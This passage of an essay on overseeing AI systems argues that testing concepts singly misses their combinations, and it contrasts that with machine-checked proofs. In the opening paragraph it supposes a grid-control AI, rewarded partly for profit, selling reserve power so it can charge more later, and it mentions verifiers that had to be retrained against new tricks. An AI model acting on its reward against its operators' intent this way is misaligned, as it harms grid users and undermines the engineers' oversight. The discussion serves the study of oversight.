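The other gap is that testing concepts one at a time doesn't show how the system uses them together. Suppose the system also has an excellent concept for forecasting electricity prices. Engineers who have learned about brittleness expect it to buy reserve power when the grid is brittle. But prices may also soon jump when the grid is brittle, so a system rewarded partly for profit might sell its reserves to be able to charge more later. Both concepts are real, and an engineer could have passed a test on each without learning that the system would do this.

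Teaching every combination is impractical, because twenty concepts form 190 pairs and more than a million sets. Hewitt and colleagues found that people can combine new words in a prompt, for example to ask for an answer that is both flattering and one sentence long, and that the model mostly complies. This lets people request combinations they have thought of, but it doesn't warn them about those the system makes unprompted. A better test would let the whole system run, pick out cases where several concepts affect the decision, and compare how accurately engineers predict those cases with how accurately they predict cases where brittleness acts alone. A large drop in accuracy would mean that their knowledge of the concept doesn't extend to its ordinary use.

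### Checking the result before learning the idea

In mathematics, people can sometimes establish that a result is correct before anyone has learned the ideas behind it. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every line follows from the axioms or from earlier lines by fixed rules. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof. The solution shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. A proof can pass the checker even if no mathematician could have found the argument, could explain it or could use its ideas on another problem.

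A proof can be checked before anyone learns from it, but in the student test people must learn the concept before their success can count as evidence for it. Proof checking is also much harder to cheat. Kirchner and colleagues had to train their verifier against new tricks in every round and could never show that it would withstand the next one. A proof checker without bugs is sound by construction, so it rejects invalid arguments however persuasive they are.

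People still have to read the statement that the proof establishes. In November 2026 the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the equations can produce infinite speeds with no outside force. Terence Tao discussed it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026). A checker would accept either proof and does not assess which question matters more. It would also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem if someone wrote a definition incorrectly.

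Engineers could use the same approach for part of the grid problem. They might require a proof that the failure of any single line after a switching decision will not overload another line. They can state that condition in the equations of the grid without knowing anything about brittleness, and a program could check the proof before the switch moves. But the proof would be only as reliable as the equations are accurate, and engineers could not use it to decide whether to leave a hospital on its generator. The system would also have to skip any switching it could not prove safe in time, including some that would have prevented a blackout.
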